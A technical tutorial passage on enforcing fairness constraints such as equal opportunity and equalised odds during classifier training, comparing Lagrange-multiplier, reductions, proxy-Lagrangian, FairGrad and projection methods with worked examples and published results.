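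The guarantee requires the slope of the violation to stay above some fixed minimum wherever the model violates a constraint. The weight must also exceed the steepest slope of the training loss divided by that minimum. A developer rarely knows either number for a neural network, and a sigmoid surrogate can break the first condition because its slope almost vanishes when the model is confident. Training may also find only a local optimum. Even so, a developer using a penalty with a set tolerance should penalise the excess over the tolerance instead of the whole gap, because a weight that is somewhat too large then does much less harm.

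## Adjusting the weight during training with Lagrange multipliers

A Lagrange multiplier spares the developer the search for a penalty weight, because the weight adjusts itself to the gap during training.

### The Lagrangian

With two groups, each of the two inequalities behind a tolerance on the TPR gap has its own multiplier:

L(θ) + λ₁(TPR_A − TPR_B − δ) + λ₂(TPR_B − TPR_A − δ)

Mathematicians call this sum the Lagrangian. Neither multiplier may be negative. Equalised odds adds the same two terms for the TNR, which makes four multipliers.

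Training adjusts the model to lower the Lagrangian and the multipliers to raise it. If a model violates either inequality, the Lagrangian has no upper limit, because the multiplier on that inequality can grow indefinitely. If a model satisfies both, the Lagrangian's largest value is the training loss. The model that minimises the Lagrangian's maximum over the multipliers is therefore the one with the lowest training loss among those within the tolerance.

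In a convex problem, the final value of a multiplier measures how fast the training loss would fall if the developer loosened the tolerance. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, note that a similar relation holds approximately in non-convex problems. In the earlier toy example, where the loss is (d − 0.20)² and d is the gap, a tolerance of 0.05 gives a final multiplier of 0.3. Loosening the tolerance to 0.06 lowers the loss from 0.0225 to 0.0196, which is about 0.3 × 0.01. A large final multiplier therefore means that even a small loosening of the tolerance would lower the loss substantially.

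### The alternating updates

Training alternates between two steps. A gradient step moves the model's parameters to lower the Lagrangian with the multipliers held still. Then each multiplier moves by a step size s times the amount by which its inequality fails:

λ₁ ← max(0, λ₁ + s × (TPR_A − TPR_B − δ))

Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, the step size is 0.5 and the multiplier starts at zero:

| Update | Gap in TPR | Gap minus tolerance | λ₁ afterwards |
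|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.105 |

The other multiplier, λ₂, stays at zero because group B's TPR never exceeds group A's. Each model update is the same as it would be under a penalty with the current weight, so using a multiplier adds little computation.

### Oscillation

In the table, the multiplier has barely fallen by the third update, although the gap is already within the tolerance. A multiplier adds up past violations, so it peaks just as the gap reaches the tolerance. The gap then keeps shrinking, the multiplier falls, and the gap widens again.

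With the toy loss, the step size determines whether the multiplier converges and how smoothly. If the model fully adapts before each update, the gap is 0.20 − λ/2 and the correct multiplier is 0.3. With a step size of 0.5, each update removes a quarter of the remaining error, so the multiplier climbs smoothly. With a step size of 3, it goes to 0.45, then 0.225, then 0.3375, and the swings halve each time. Above 4, the swings grow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off for agents trained under safety limits, where a multiplier that reacts too slowly leaves the limit violated and one that reacts too strongly makes the agent overly cautious.

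In 2020 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed a remedy from control engineering, which is to update the multipliers with a PID controller, a standard device for steering a machine towards a target. The simpler PI controller sets the multiplier to the usual running total plus a term proportional to the current violation. If that term has a weight of 0.5, the multiplier in the table becomes 0.150, 0.145 and 0.100. It starts higher than the running total alone and begins to fall while the gap is still too wide, so there is less pressure to overshoot.

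*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) adds a moving average that smooths the measured violation. On a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, this method was the only one tested that converged to the correct multipliers. It also made training more stable in fairness experiments.

### Adding a squared term

An augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier with a squared penalty. If the constraint is that the gap d must be exactly zero, the model minimises

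L(θ) + λd + (ρ/2)d²

A squared penalty alone never quite closes the gap. Here the multiplier closes it and the squared term steadies training, so the squared term's weight ρ can stay moderate. The derivative of the two terms with respect to the gap d is λ + ρd, which is again a running total plus a term proportional to the current violation. In the toy example, the multiplier never overshoots if its step size equals ρ.

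*FairALM* (Lokhande, Akash and colleagues, 2020) discourages large changes in the multiplier by subtracting (λ − λ_t)²/(2η) from the Lagrangian, where λ_t is the current multiplier. The best multiplier is then λ_t + ηd, where d is the difference between groups that the constraint requires to be zero. Substituting it back gives λ_t·d + (η/2)d². For a finite list of classifiers, the paper proves that the average over T rounds approaches a solution at a rate of about 1/T, ignoring logarithms, compared with 1/√T for older methods.

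Their version for neural networks departs from this formula. For equal opportunity, it adds λ times the gap in miss rates plus η times the sum of the two miss rates. The η term rewards the network for finding more positives in both groups, whatever the gap, so some of any improvement may not be due to the augmented Lagrangian.

One test of this method used photographs of celebrities, with networks predicting whether annotators had labelled a face attractive. In a small network, the gap between men and women fell from 28 percentage points to 3. A larger network missed 17.0% of the positives among men and 6.6% among women, a gap of 10.4 points, with a test error of 24.5%. This was a modest gain over the best earlier method in the comparison, which had a gap of 12.4 points and an error of 24.1%. Training was visibly steadier than with a squared penalty alone.

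On images of people doing things such as cooking or driving, the method reached a gap of zero for all four pairs of activities. An ordinary Lagrangian left gaps of up to 12 points but made fewer errors on three of the four pairs. The zeros probably understate the true gaps, because Lokhande and colleagues report the smallest gap among settings with at least 90% of the best accuracy.

### Collapse to constant predictions

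A multiplier that grows too large can cause a worse problem than oscillation, because a classifier that rejects everyone has no gap and becomes the best choice at a high enough weight. The invented lender's model has an error rate of 0.135 and a TPR gap of 0.20. Rejecting all 2,000 applicants gives an error rate of 0.35 and a gap of zero. Once the multiplier passes (0.35 − 0.135)/0.20 = 1.075, the Lagrangian is lower for rejecting everyone than for the original model. If the gap stayed at 0.20 with the settings in the table, the multiplier would pass this value in 15 updates.

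The danger is greatest when the model responds slowly. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, warn that Lagrangian methods can make training harder and less stable, partly because a surrogate's slope may be close to zero over large regions. In such a region the model hardly changes, so the gap persists and the multiplier keeps rising.

A tolerance above zero helps because λ₁ then starts to fall once the gap is below the tolerance, rather than only after the gap has changed sign. A cap on the multipliers, a smaller step size and an additional constraint that sets a minimum TPR for each group also help. A developer should still watch the acceptance rate during training, because a collapsed model also has a small gap.

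### When no single model is the answer

Sometimes the multiplier cannot settle even with a tiny step size. In the previous section's three-model example, no weight leads training to select Model 2, the best single choice under a tolerance of 0.05. Suppose the step size is 0.5. When the multiplier is below 0.15, training selects Model 1, whose gap of 0.20 raises the multiplier by 0.075. When it is above 0.15, training selects Model 3, which has no gap and lowers the multiplier by 0.025. The multiplier therefore keeps moving back and forth across 0.15, and training selects Model 3 three times as often as Model 1.

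Stopping training at an arbitrary point gives a poor result, since Model 1 exceeds the tolerance and Model 3 is needlessly inaccurate. But a lender could keep all the models produced during training and pick one at random for each applicant, which gives the same mixture that outperformed Model 2 in the previous section.

A saddle point is a choice of model and multipliers at which changing the model cannot lower the Lagrangian and changing the multipliers cannot raise it. In this example, no single model forms a saddle point with any multiplier, but the random mixture does with a multiplier of 0.15. This is why two of the best-known methods return a randomised classifier.

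### The reductions approach

Agarwal and colleagues turn fair training into a series of ordinary training problems with weighted cases. Their method covers any criterion that limits a weighted sum of moments. A moment is an average over a set of people whose membership doesn't depend on the model, such as the acceptance rate among group A's positives. Equalised odds compares each group's acceptance rate with the overall rate, separately for positives and negatives, which gives eight inequalities for two groups. Precision doesn't qualify because it is an average over the people the model accepts.

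The method searches over random mixtures of classifiers from the start. A mixture's error rate and moments are weighted averages of its members' error rates and moments, so the Lagrangian is linear in the mixing weights. With a cap on the multipliers, a saddle point always exists.

Each inequality k has a running score r_k, which starts at zero. A round has three steps:

1. Set each multiplier to λ_k = B·exp(r_k) ÷ (1 + the sum of exp(r_j) over all inequalities). This keeps the total below the cap B.
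2. Train a classifier that minimises the error plus the multipliers' terms.
3. Add to each r_k a step size times the amount by which the new classifier breaks inequality k.

Because the scores go through an exponential, this is called an exponentiated-gradient update, and it shifts weight quickly towards the inequalities that fail most.

The second step is cost-sensitive classification, in which each decision about each person has its own cost. For equal opportunity, accepting a positive in group A has the extra cost

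λ_A/p_A − (λ_A + λ_B)/p

Here p_A is the share of all applicants who are positives in group A, and p is the share who are positives in either group. Each group has one multiplier for when its rate is above the overall rate and one for when it is below, and λ_A is group A's first multiplier minus its second.

In round one, the opposing multipliers cancel, so the learner returns the unconstrained model. Suppose this is the invented lender's model, B is 1, the step size is 2 and the tolerance is zero. Group A's TPR is 0.057 above the overall rate and group B's is 0.143 below it. After the update, λ_A is 0.045 and λ_B is −0.114. With p_A = 0.25, p_B = 0.10 and p = 0.35, accepting a creditworthy applicant adds 0.38 to the loss in group A and subtracts 0.94 from it in group B. The learner therefore trains the next model with a weight of 0.62 on each creditworthy applicant in group A, 1.94 on each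 in group B and 1 on everyone else. An absolute penalty with a weight of 0.094 has the same effect, by the reweighting formulas in the previous section.

Any learner that accepts weighted cases can carry out this step, including decision trees, which have no gradient. But if the extra penalty in group A rises above 1, the method relabels that group's creditworthy applicants as people to reject before passing them to the learner. Jiang and Nachum object that the law may treat this as training on falsified data.

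The procedure stops when neither side can gain more than a chosen amount ν by changing its choice. Apart from sampling error, the mixture's error rate is then at most 2ν above that of the best permitted mixture, and each gap exceeds its limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. For equalised odds with G groups, the procedure takes at most 16B² ln(4G + 1)/ν² rounds.

Under this guarantee, keeping the excess gap to 0.05 with ν = 0.05 requires B = 22, which puts the limit for two groups at about 6.8 million rounds, with a model trained in each round. This is the worst case, and real data may need far fewer rounds. The proof also assumes that the learner finds the best classifier for each set of costs, which logistic regression only approximates.

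The experiments are more encouraging. Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and boosted decision trees on four data sets of 7,918 to 60,420 people. For equalised odds, their method generally matched or beat adjusting thresholds after training. The threshold-adjusted models had gaps statistically indistinguishable from zero, but some made more errors than the mixtures did at similar gaps. On most data sets, almost every method narrowed the gaps substantially with little loss of accuracy. The exception was Dutch census data on who holds a prestigious job, where the error rate rose most in relative terms.

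They also describe a way to get a single model. With two groups, equalised odds needs only two numbers, one to adjust the costs for positives and one for negatives, so a developer can try a grid of values and keep the best model. On training data, the grid search sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps between groups, but on test data it did about as well as the full method. With four groups, the grid has six dimensions, which is too many to search.

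### More than two classes

Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extend the method to any number of classes. Their version of equalised odds requires each decision to be equally common across groups for each true label. Suppose a hospital model sends patients home, to a ward or to intensive care. Among patients who need a ward, the share wrongly sent home must match across groups, as must the share wrongly sent to intensive care. With three true labels and three decisions, there are nine shares to compare per group. This requirement is stricter than the definition by Zhang, Li and colleagues, which compares only correct decisions.

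In each round, every training case gets one weight per class, which combines the cost of an error with the current multipliers. The learner then trains with each case labelled as its highest-weighted class, so the method routinely relabels cases. After T rounds, the distance from a saddle point is a term proportional to 1/√T plus the learner's own error.

Boubekraoui and colleagues tested three versions of the method on seven multi-class data sets with logistic regression. The equalised-odds version gave one of the best available trade-offs between performance and fairness in 18 of 21 comparisons, against 11 for the demographic-parity version and 12 for the version that combined both criteria. Predictive performance fell on the data set with the most classes, and with random forests the method lost its lead to a technique that resamples the training data. One of the data sets grades wine,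 with the type of wine as the protected attribute, so the results are better evidence about the optimisation than about fairness to people.

The version that combines demographic parity with equalised odds should be used with caution, because the two criteria conflict when groups differ in their share of positives. Agarwal and colleagues note that their guarantees become empty when criteria contradict each other, so the combination can work only as a compromise. Picking the wrong criterion can also do harm, as on the Adult income data, where enforcing demographic parity alone made the model worse on the measures based on error rates.

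### True rates for the multiplier, surrogates for the model

Gradient descent on the Lagrangian brings back the problem of surrogates. If a developer replaces the TPR with a surrogate everywhere, the multiplier enforces a tolerance on the surrogate gap, which may be far from the true gap. In the earlier example with four positives per group, the log-sigmoid sum was 1.88 when the true gap was 0.50. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a step size of 0.5, the multiplier would rise by 0.915 in one step instead of 0.225, and it would keep rising long after the true gap had closed.

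In *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) noticed that only the model's update needs a gradient of the rates. The multipliers' update needs just the rates' values, which can be found by counting. The paper's proxy-Lagrangian therefore uses the surrogate to update the model and the true rates to update the multipliers, which set how strongly the constraints affect the model's update.

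With an ordinary Lagrangian, training is a zero-sum game in which the model lowers the same function that the multipliers raise. In the proxy-Lagrangian each side has its own function, so the game need not have a saddle point, and finding an equilibrium of such games is computationally hard even when each side has a finite list of options. Cotter and colleagues prove that a random mixture of the models from training nearly satisfies the true constraints under a weaker condition than equilibrium. On average over training, the model must do nearly as well as any fixed alternative, and the multipliers must do nearly as well as they would have if one choice had been consistently swapped for another.

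The proof compares the mixture's accuracy with the accuracy of the best model that satisfies the surrogate constraints, so in theory the method is no more accurate than using the surrogate throughout. The proof also assumes convex functions or a perfect optimiser, neither of which a developer has for a neural network.

A mixture of thousands of networks would be too unwieldy to use. Cotter and colleagues shrink it by finding the best mixing weights for the saved models with a linear programme, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. The solution needs at most one more model than there are constraints.

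They tested equal opportunity on Adult with linear models, 32,561 people for training and validation, and 16,281 for testing. The TPR of women, men, black people and white people each had to be at least 95% of the overall TPR. The table gives the test results for the two groups that fell short without a constraint:

| | Models in the mixture | Error rate | Women's TPR as a share of the overall TPR | Black people's TPR as a share of the overall TPR |
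|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Surrogate for both updates | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 126% |
| Surrogate for both, shrunk | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Proxy-Lagrangian | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, shrunk | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

Using the surrogate for both updates overshot badly. The constraint set only a minimum, so these models satisfied it while opening a gap in the other direction. The shrunk proxy-Lagrangian came within a percentage point of the target for both groups without losing accuracy. It met the 95% limit on the training data but narrowly missed it on the test data. A later section discusses this problem and the remedy of updating the multipliers on separate data.

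This result comes from linear models on a single data set, and it doesn't always carry over. In the image experiments of Lokhande and colleagues, the proxy-Lagrangian gave exactly the same figures as an ordinary Lagrangian on three pairs of activities and did much worse on the fourth. Still, counting the true rates takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to update a multiplier with a surrogate.

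### The objection to deciding by lottery

A randomised classifier may give different answers to two applicants with identical features, or refuse an applicant one day and accept them the next. The groups' TPRs match on average, but this doesn't help an applicant who is randomly assigned the stricter model. Cotter and colleagues concede that randomised classifiers are often unacceptable in real applications.

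Choosing a model at random affects only people on whom the models disagree, and a lender can fix each person's draw so that reapplying doesn't change the result. But the choice is still arbitrary. A bank that has to explain a refusal would have to admit that another of its models would have approved the applicant.

Cotter and colleagues suggest replacing the mixture with a weighted average or a vote, but the resulting model can violate the constraint. If the lender's tolerance were 0.15, the best mixture of the three models would use Model 1 for 75% of applicants and Model 3 for the rest. A weighted vote would always match Model 1's prediction, so the gap would return to 0.20. A developer who converts a mixture into a single model therefore has to measure the gap again.

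A sufficiently flexible model may not need a lottery. Barthakur and Chamon build their theory on sets of functions in which any two members can be combined, using one for some inputs and the other for the rest. A model of that kind could apply Model 3 to three-quarters of applicants and Model 1 to the others by itself. They prove that this removes the difficulty in the three-model example, even for non-convex losses, provided the features vary continuously. The functions that a large neural network can represent come close to forming such a set. The division of applicants might be as arbitrary as a lottery, but the same applicant would get the same answer every time.

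That helps explain why many developers keep the last model from training. The theory doesn't guarantee that this model satisfies the constraints, though Barthakur and Chamon cite evidence that this is seldom a serious problem in practice.

### Group weights in a single model

*FairGrad* (Maheshwari and Perrot, 2022) trains a single model. It divides people by group and true label, and gives each set a weight in the training loss. After every minibatch, it updates the multipliers using the actual error rates in that batch, then computes the weights from the multipliers. It then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss, so a developer only has to replace the loss function.

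They recommend a step size of 0.01 for the multipliers. If the invented lender's gap stayed the same for 100 updates, each creditworthy applicant's weight would fall from 1 to 0.53 in group A and rise to 2.18 in group B. Allowing a tolerance doubles the number of multipliers, as in the Lagrangian at the start of this section.

Jiang and Nachum had also turned multiplier-like coefficients into weights, but they used an exponential, which keeps every weight positive. FairGrad allows negative weights, which reward the model for misclassifying people. Maheshwari and Perrot prove that negative weights are sometimes unavoidable if a developer insists on exactly equal accuracy in every group. This happens when some unequal model is more accurate for its worst-off group than the best equal model is for any group, so equality requires lowering accuracy for everyone. A negative weight is therefore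 a useful warning, and a developer who sees one should consider loosening the tolerance before training further.

FairGrad is not guaranteed to reach a saddle point. In tests on ten data sets, it generally had smaller gaps and slightly lower accuracy than the other methods, which included those of Agarwal and colleagues and Cotter and colleagues, but no method was consistently best. When Maheshwari and Perrot fine-tuned an image network to predict age under equalised odds across races, the average deviation from the overall rates fell by 39%, from 0.084 to 0.051. Accuracy fell from 68.7% to 64.9%, a large loss for that improvement.

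### Requiring exact equality

FairGrad's basic version demands equal rates with no tolerance. An equality constraint needs only one multiplier, which can be positive or negative, and its update has no floor at zero:

λ ← λ + s × (TPR_A − TPR_B)

Equality constraints make the update simpler but the theory harder. The usual guarantees for inequalities require at least one model that satisfies every constraint with room to spare, which is impossible for an equality. Barthakur and Chamon instead require that a model exist for every combination of small violations. For equalised odds, the lender would need a model with a TPR gap of 0.01 and a TNR gap of −0.01, another with both gaps at 0.01, and so on for every other combination of small gaps.

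This condition fails if any constraint is redundant. When a developer compares both groups with the overall TPR, group A can be above it only if group B is below it, so one of the two equalities is redundant and the developer has to drop it. Unlike the bound for inequalities, the error bound for equalities also depends on how far the model's parameters must move when the constraints shift slightly.

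Rewriting the equality as a limit of zero on the squared gap doesn't avoid these requirements. It permits the same models but invalidates the existing guarantees. The toy loss shows why, since a squared penalty leaves a gap of 0.20/(1 + λ) and the multiplier λ would have to grow without limit to close it.

Barthakur and Chamon argue that exact equality spares the developer from choosing a tolerance. In their test on COMPAS under demographic parity, a tolerance of 0.0001 gave almost the same result as exact equality, while 0.01 left a noticeably larger difference between groups. The argument is less convincing for error rates, because chance can change the measured TPR of a small group considerably. A small tolerance makes the problem easier to solve and gives up little.

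## Why projection is harder for true positive and true negative rates

A multiplier brings a model within the tolerance over many updates. Projection does so after every gradient step, by replacing the parameters with the nearest ones that satisfy the constraint. How hard this is depends on the shape of the set of parameters that satisfy it. A common surrogate for demographic parity gives this set a very simple shape, but many surrogates for the TPR and TNR do not.

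### Projecting onto a fixed linear constraint

In a linear model without an intercept, an applicant's score is θ·x. The surrogate is the covariance between group and score, which with two groups is proportional to the difference in mean score. A mean of θ·x is linear in θ, so limiting the covariance gives

|a·θ| ≤ c

Here c is the limit, and the vector a holds the covariance of each feature with the group. Because a depends on the data but not on θ, the developer computes it once, before training.

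Suppose a = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 0.5, and a gradient step has produced θ = (2, 1). Then a·θ = 2, which is 1.5 over the limit. The permitted set is a strip between two parallel lines, and the shortest way back to it runs along a:

θ ← θ − ((a·θ − c) ÷ ‖a‖²) × a

The length ‖a‖ is 1 here, so the new parameters are (2, 1) − 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.1, −0.2), and a·θ is exactly 0.5.

The strip is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. Each point outside the strip therefore has exactly one nearest point in it. If the loss is also convex and the step sizes are suitable, projected gradient descent, which alternates gradient steps with projections, leads to the best permitted model.

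### Three optimisers compared

Kilbertus and colleagues compared three ways of imposing this constraint on logistic regression. In their set-up, a company and a regulator train the model together on encrypted data. Encrypted arithmetic is slow and allows only 16 bits on each side of the point, which rules out the solver that researchers normally use for this problem. They therefore tried methods that add little to ordinary gradient descent:

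- Lagrange multipliers add λ × max(0, |a·θ| − c) to the loss and raise λ whenever the model exceeds the limit. Unlike the multipliers in the previous section, λ never falls, but it has no effect while the model satisfies the constraint.
- The projected gradient method removes part of the gradient while the model exceeds the limit.
- A log barrier adds −(1/t) × [log(c + a·θ) + log(c − a·θ)] to the loss. This term grows without limit as the model approaches the edge of the permitted set. Raising t during training lets the model move closer to the edge.

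They used five real data sets with between 512 and 65,536 training cases: Adult, COMPAS, German credit records, a bank's marketing records and police stops in New York. They also used a synthetic set in which they could control how strongly the group correlated with the label. They varied c from 0.0001 to 1, and their baseline was the normal solver without encryption.

Multipliers were the most robust, with accuracy staying within 4% of the baseline on all six data sets and at every limit. The log barrier often broke down at tight limits, where its gradient can jump from almost zero to a very large value in a single step. The projected gradient method also failed at tight limits and was unreliable on the bank data. In most cases it satisfied the constraint but left the groups' acceptance rates unequal.

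All three methods had trouble with COMPAS, where the model had to satisfy a constraint for each of seven protected attributes. As the limits tightened, the models tended to collapse to negative predictions sooner than the baseline did.

### Why their projected step does not repair a violation

The method that Kilbertus and colleagues call projected gradient descent differs from the procedure above, because it projects the gradient and not the parameters. With one constraint, and g for the gradient of the loss, the step while the model exceeds the limit is

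θ ← θ − η × (g − ((a·g) ÷ ‖a‖²) × a)

The part in the outer brackets is perpendicular to a, so the step cannot change a·θ. With θ = (2, 1) again, g = (1, 2) and η = 0.1, removing the part of g along a leaves (−0.32, 0.24), and the step leads to (2.032, 0.976). There a·θ is still 2, so the violation is as large as before.

An ordinary gradient step would have moved θ to (1.9, 0.8) and lowered a·θ to 1.78. The projected step stops a violation from growing, but here it also prevents an improvement that the ordinary step would have made.

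This does little harm if training starts inside the permitted set with a small learning rate, because the model crosses the limit by less than one step and a·θ then stays at the value it reached. But if training starts from an already trained, unfair model, this method never brings the model within the limit.

### Satisfying the constraint by shrinking the parameters

Kilbertus and colleagues give a different explanation for the unequal acceptance rates. The parameters (0.5, 0.25) are a quarter of (2, 1), and their a·θ is 0.5, so they meet the constraint. As with the sigmoid surrogate, shrinking the scores changes no decisions, but projecting (2, 1) to (1.1, −0.2) changes the direction of θ and some of the decisions.

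The logistic loss should work against shrinking. The loss and the constraint are both convex here, so every method that runs to completion should reach the same lowest loss. The projected gradient method did not, which suggests that it stopped short or hit numerical problems. Kilbertus and colleagues found that the matrix it has to invert was sometimes nearly singular. Their results are therefore good evidence against this version of the method but provide little evidence about projecting the parameters in general.

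Setting c to zero removes the loophole. Shrinking (2, 1) can't bring a·θ to zero unless θ itself becomes zero, whereas projection gives (0.8, −0.6). The gradient version also works with this limit, as long as training starts at θ = 0 and projects every gradient, because a·θ then stays at zero. A developer could instead limit a·θ divided by the length of θ, which shrinking doesn't change (it is 0.89 for both (2, 1) and (0.5, 0.25)), but the permitted set would no longer be convex.

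### The untested claim about error rates

All of these experiments concerned demographic parity. Kilbertus and colleagues say in a single sentence that balancing the TPR or TNR is simple with multipliers but "harder for projected gradient descent". They did not test this. Kilbertus's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, repeats the claim, also without a test.

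The thesis also argues that when acceptance rates are equal, the covariance will be close to zero in large samples. That is not true in general, and one of Zhang, Wu and Wu's small data sets is a counterexample. So even for demographic parity, projection is easy only because the developer has replaced the acceptance rates with the covariance, which is simpler.

### What makes projection harder

The constraint that Zafar and colleagues place on the covariance over mistakes also limits a·θ, but here a depends on which positives the model currently rejects, so it changes as θ changes.

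Suppose, for example, that a model has two weights and each group has one creditworthy applicant, with features (1, 0) in group A and (0, 1) in group B. Their scores are then the two weights. The surrogate compares their shortfalls, meaning how far each score lies below zero.

| Weights | Shortfall in A | Shortfall in B | Surrogate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2, −2) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
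| (−1, 0), halfway between them | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a limit of zero, (0, 2) and (−2, −2) satisfy the constraint but the point halfway between them doesn't, so the permitted set is not convex. There can also be more than one nearest permitted point. From (−1, 0.41), the points (0, 0.41) and (−0.29, −0.29) are equally close, to two decimal places. At (0, 0.41), A's applicant is exactly on the cut-off and the model accepts B's. At (−0.29, −0.29), the model rejects both. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the projection return a very different model.

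A moving constraint also requires much more computation. On the police-stop data, which has 65,536 cases and 23 features, computing *a* takes about 1.5 million multiplications. Demographic parity requires this computation once, but a constraint on mistakes requires it at each of roughly 15,000 updates. By comparison, scoring a minibatch of 64 cases takes only about 1,500 multiplications.

Without surrogates, a developer would have to project onto the parameters whose actual TPRs are within the tolerance. This is hard because the TPR has no usable slope, so finding the nearest permitted model means deciding which applicants should cross the cut-off. To come within a tolerance of 0.05 without changing group A's rate, the invented lender has to accept 30 of the 80 creditworthy applicants it now rejects in group B. There are about 9 × 10²¹ ways to choose them. A linear model can produce only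 a small fraction of those choices, but the developer still has to search through separate cases instead of following a slope.

**A neural network has no simple permitted set.** Even a surrogate that is linear in the scores is not linear in a network's parameters. For example, a network with one feature x might compute the score w₁w₂x. If the mean of x differs by 1 between the two groups' positives, the gap in mean score is w₁w₂. With a limit of 1 on this gap, the points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are permitted, but their midpoint (2, 2) has a gap of 4 and is not. A developer can find the nearest permitted point by hand in this example, but with thousands of parameters there is no formula for it, and searching for it at every step would itself be a hard optimisation problem.

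**A minibatch gives only a partial measure of the constraint.** Kilbertus and colleagues suggest saving time by evaluating the constraint on the current minibatch, but warn that the model may then violate the full constraint. A minibatch of 64 from the invented lender's data contains fewer than three rejected positives from group B on average, so the measured gap is noisy. Projection is especially sensitive to this noise because it corrects the whole measured violation at once. Suppose the true gap is zero, but half the minibatches have a measured gap of 0.2 in favour of A and half have the same gap in favour of B. A multiplier for exact equality would rise and fall by equal amounts, whereas projection would move the model at every step to correct a gap that doesn't exist.

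Of these four obstacles, only the dependence on current mistakes is specific to error rates. Actual acceptance rates jump just as true positive rates do, and a neural network complicates demographic parity just as much.

### When the difficulty disappears

Projection is as easy for equal opportunity as for demographic parity if the surrogate is the difference in mean score among positives. The constraint is again |a·θ| ≤ c, where a is now the average features of group A's positives minus those of group B's. The true labels don't change during training, so a is fixed and the developer computes it only once. The permitted set is a strip, and the projection formula is the same. An intercept doesn't affect the constraint because it cancels out of the difference in means.

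Equalised odds adds a second strip, for the mean score among negatives. The permitted set is the overlap of the two strips, which is also convex, but projecting onto one strip and then the other doesn't always give the nearest point. Suppose the constraint for positives is the one in the first example and the constraint for negatives limits the first weight to between −0.8 and 0.8. Starting from (2, 1), projecting onto each in turn leads to (1.1, −0.2) and then (0.8, −0.2). The nearest point that meets both constraints is the corner at (0.8, 0.025). Finding it requires solving a small quadratic programme, which standard software does almost instantly for two constraints.

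Projection is unnecessary when the limit is zero. Requiring a·θ = 0 has the same effect on the scores as removing the part of every applicant's features that lies along a. A developer can remove that part before training and then fit an ordinary logistic regression.

The exception also covers the last layer of a neural network if the developer freezes all the others. The score is then a linear function of the last layer's weights, and a is the difference between the average internal features of the two groups' positives. This could suit a developer who adapts a pre-trained network, but the network cannot learn fairer features.

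Projection is harder for error rates when the constraint uses the covariance over mistakes, but not when it uses the mean score among positives. The mean-score surrogate has the most known failures, though, and shrinking θ still satisfies it easily. A developer who projects onto it should set the bound c close to zero and choose between trained models by their actual gaps in error rates.

### Linearising the constraint at each step

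If the permitted set has an awkward shape, a developer can replace it at each step with a simpler one. The Stochastic Ghost method, which Francisco Facchinei and Vyacheslav Kungurtsev proposed in 2023, does this by treating the constraint as if it were linear near the current parameters. As Kliachkin and colleagues describe it, the method finds the step d that solves

minimise ∇L·d + (τ/2)‖d‖² subject to C + ∇C·d ≤ κ

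Here L is the training loss and C is the amount by which the model exceeds the tolerance. There is one such inequality for each constraint. The constant τ controls the length of the step, and a separate cap limits how far any one parameter can move. The method recalculates the slack κ at each step so that a solution always exists.

This is also a form of projection. Without the constraint, the best step would be −∇L/τ, an ordinary gradient descent step with a learning rate of 1/τ. The constrained solution is the permitted step closest to it. Because the inequality includes the current violation C, the step also corrects the violation, unlike the projected gradient of Kilbertus and colleagues.

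The approximation can work well, as the two-weight network shows. If we start at (2, 2), where the gap is 4 and the limit is 1, and ignore the training loss, the slack and the cap, the first step leads to (1.25, 1.25), where the gap is 1.56. The second step reduces the gap to 1.05 and the third to 1.0006, very close to the edge of the permitted set but not on it. The approximation is less reliable for the covariance over mistakes, whose slope changes abruptly when an applicant crosses the cut-off.

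Minibatches cause a further complication. The average of the solutions from many minibatches is not the solution for the full data, because the best step is not a linear function of the sampled numbers. Stochastic Ghost removes this bias in four moves:

1. Draw a random whole number N, which equals n with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿp₀.
2. Sample one case on its own, and separately a batch of 2^(N+1) cases, which is then split into two halves.
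3. Solve the problem above for the single case, the whole batch and each half.
4. Take the batch's solution minus the average of the halves' solutions, divide by the probability of drawing N, and add the single case's solution.

On average, the corrections add up to the difference between using one case and using a very large batch, but they also add noise. With p₀ = 0.5, the probability of drawing N = 3 is 1/16, so the method multiplies that correction by 16. This is consistent with the variable training that Kliachkin and colleagues saw in the benchmark covered in a later section.

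The theory behind the method assumes that the loss and the constraint both have smoothly changing gradients. Many neural networks don't satisfy this assumption, and Kliachkin and colleagues know of no algorithm with guarantees for constrained training in general. In their experiments, they limited differences between the groups' overall losses, so they didn't test the method on equal opportunity.

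Their toolkit includes a formula for equalised odds, but it adds the difference in loss among positives to the difference among negatives and limits the total, so opposite differences can cancel. The invented lender's miss rate is 0.20 higher in group B, and its false positive rate is 0.05 lower. Adding such signed differences would give 0.15, and the total could be zero if the opposing gap were larger. Separate constraints for positives and negatives avoid this.

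### Projecting predictions instead of parameters

A model's scores are much easier to project than its parameters, because a limit on a difference in mean scores is linear in the scores, whatever model produced them. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* uses this property in a "fairness layer" at the end of a neural network. The layer takes the raw scores for a batch of people and returns the closest set of scores that satisfies the constraint.

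Suppose a batch contains 60 people from group A and 40 from group B, the mean score is 1.0 higher in A, and the limit on that difference is zero. Subtracting 0.4 from every score in A and adding 0.6 to every score in B gives the closest permitted scores by squared distance. This is equivalent to giving each group its own cut-off. The layer therefore needs each person's group as an input when it makes a prediction, which is a serious obstacle for American lenders and employers.

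While the network trains, the layer removes any part of the gradient that would push the scores outside the permitted set and leaves the rest unchanged. The projected gradient of Kilbertus and colleagues uses the same formula, but here the layer has already moved the scores inside the limit, so no violation persists.

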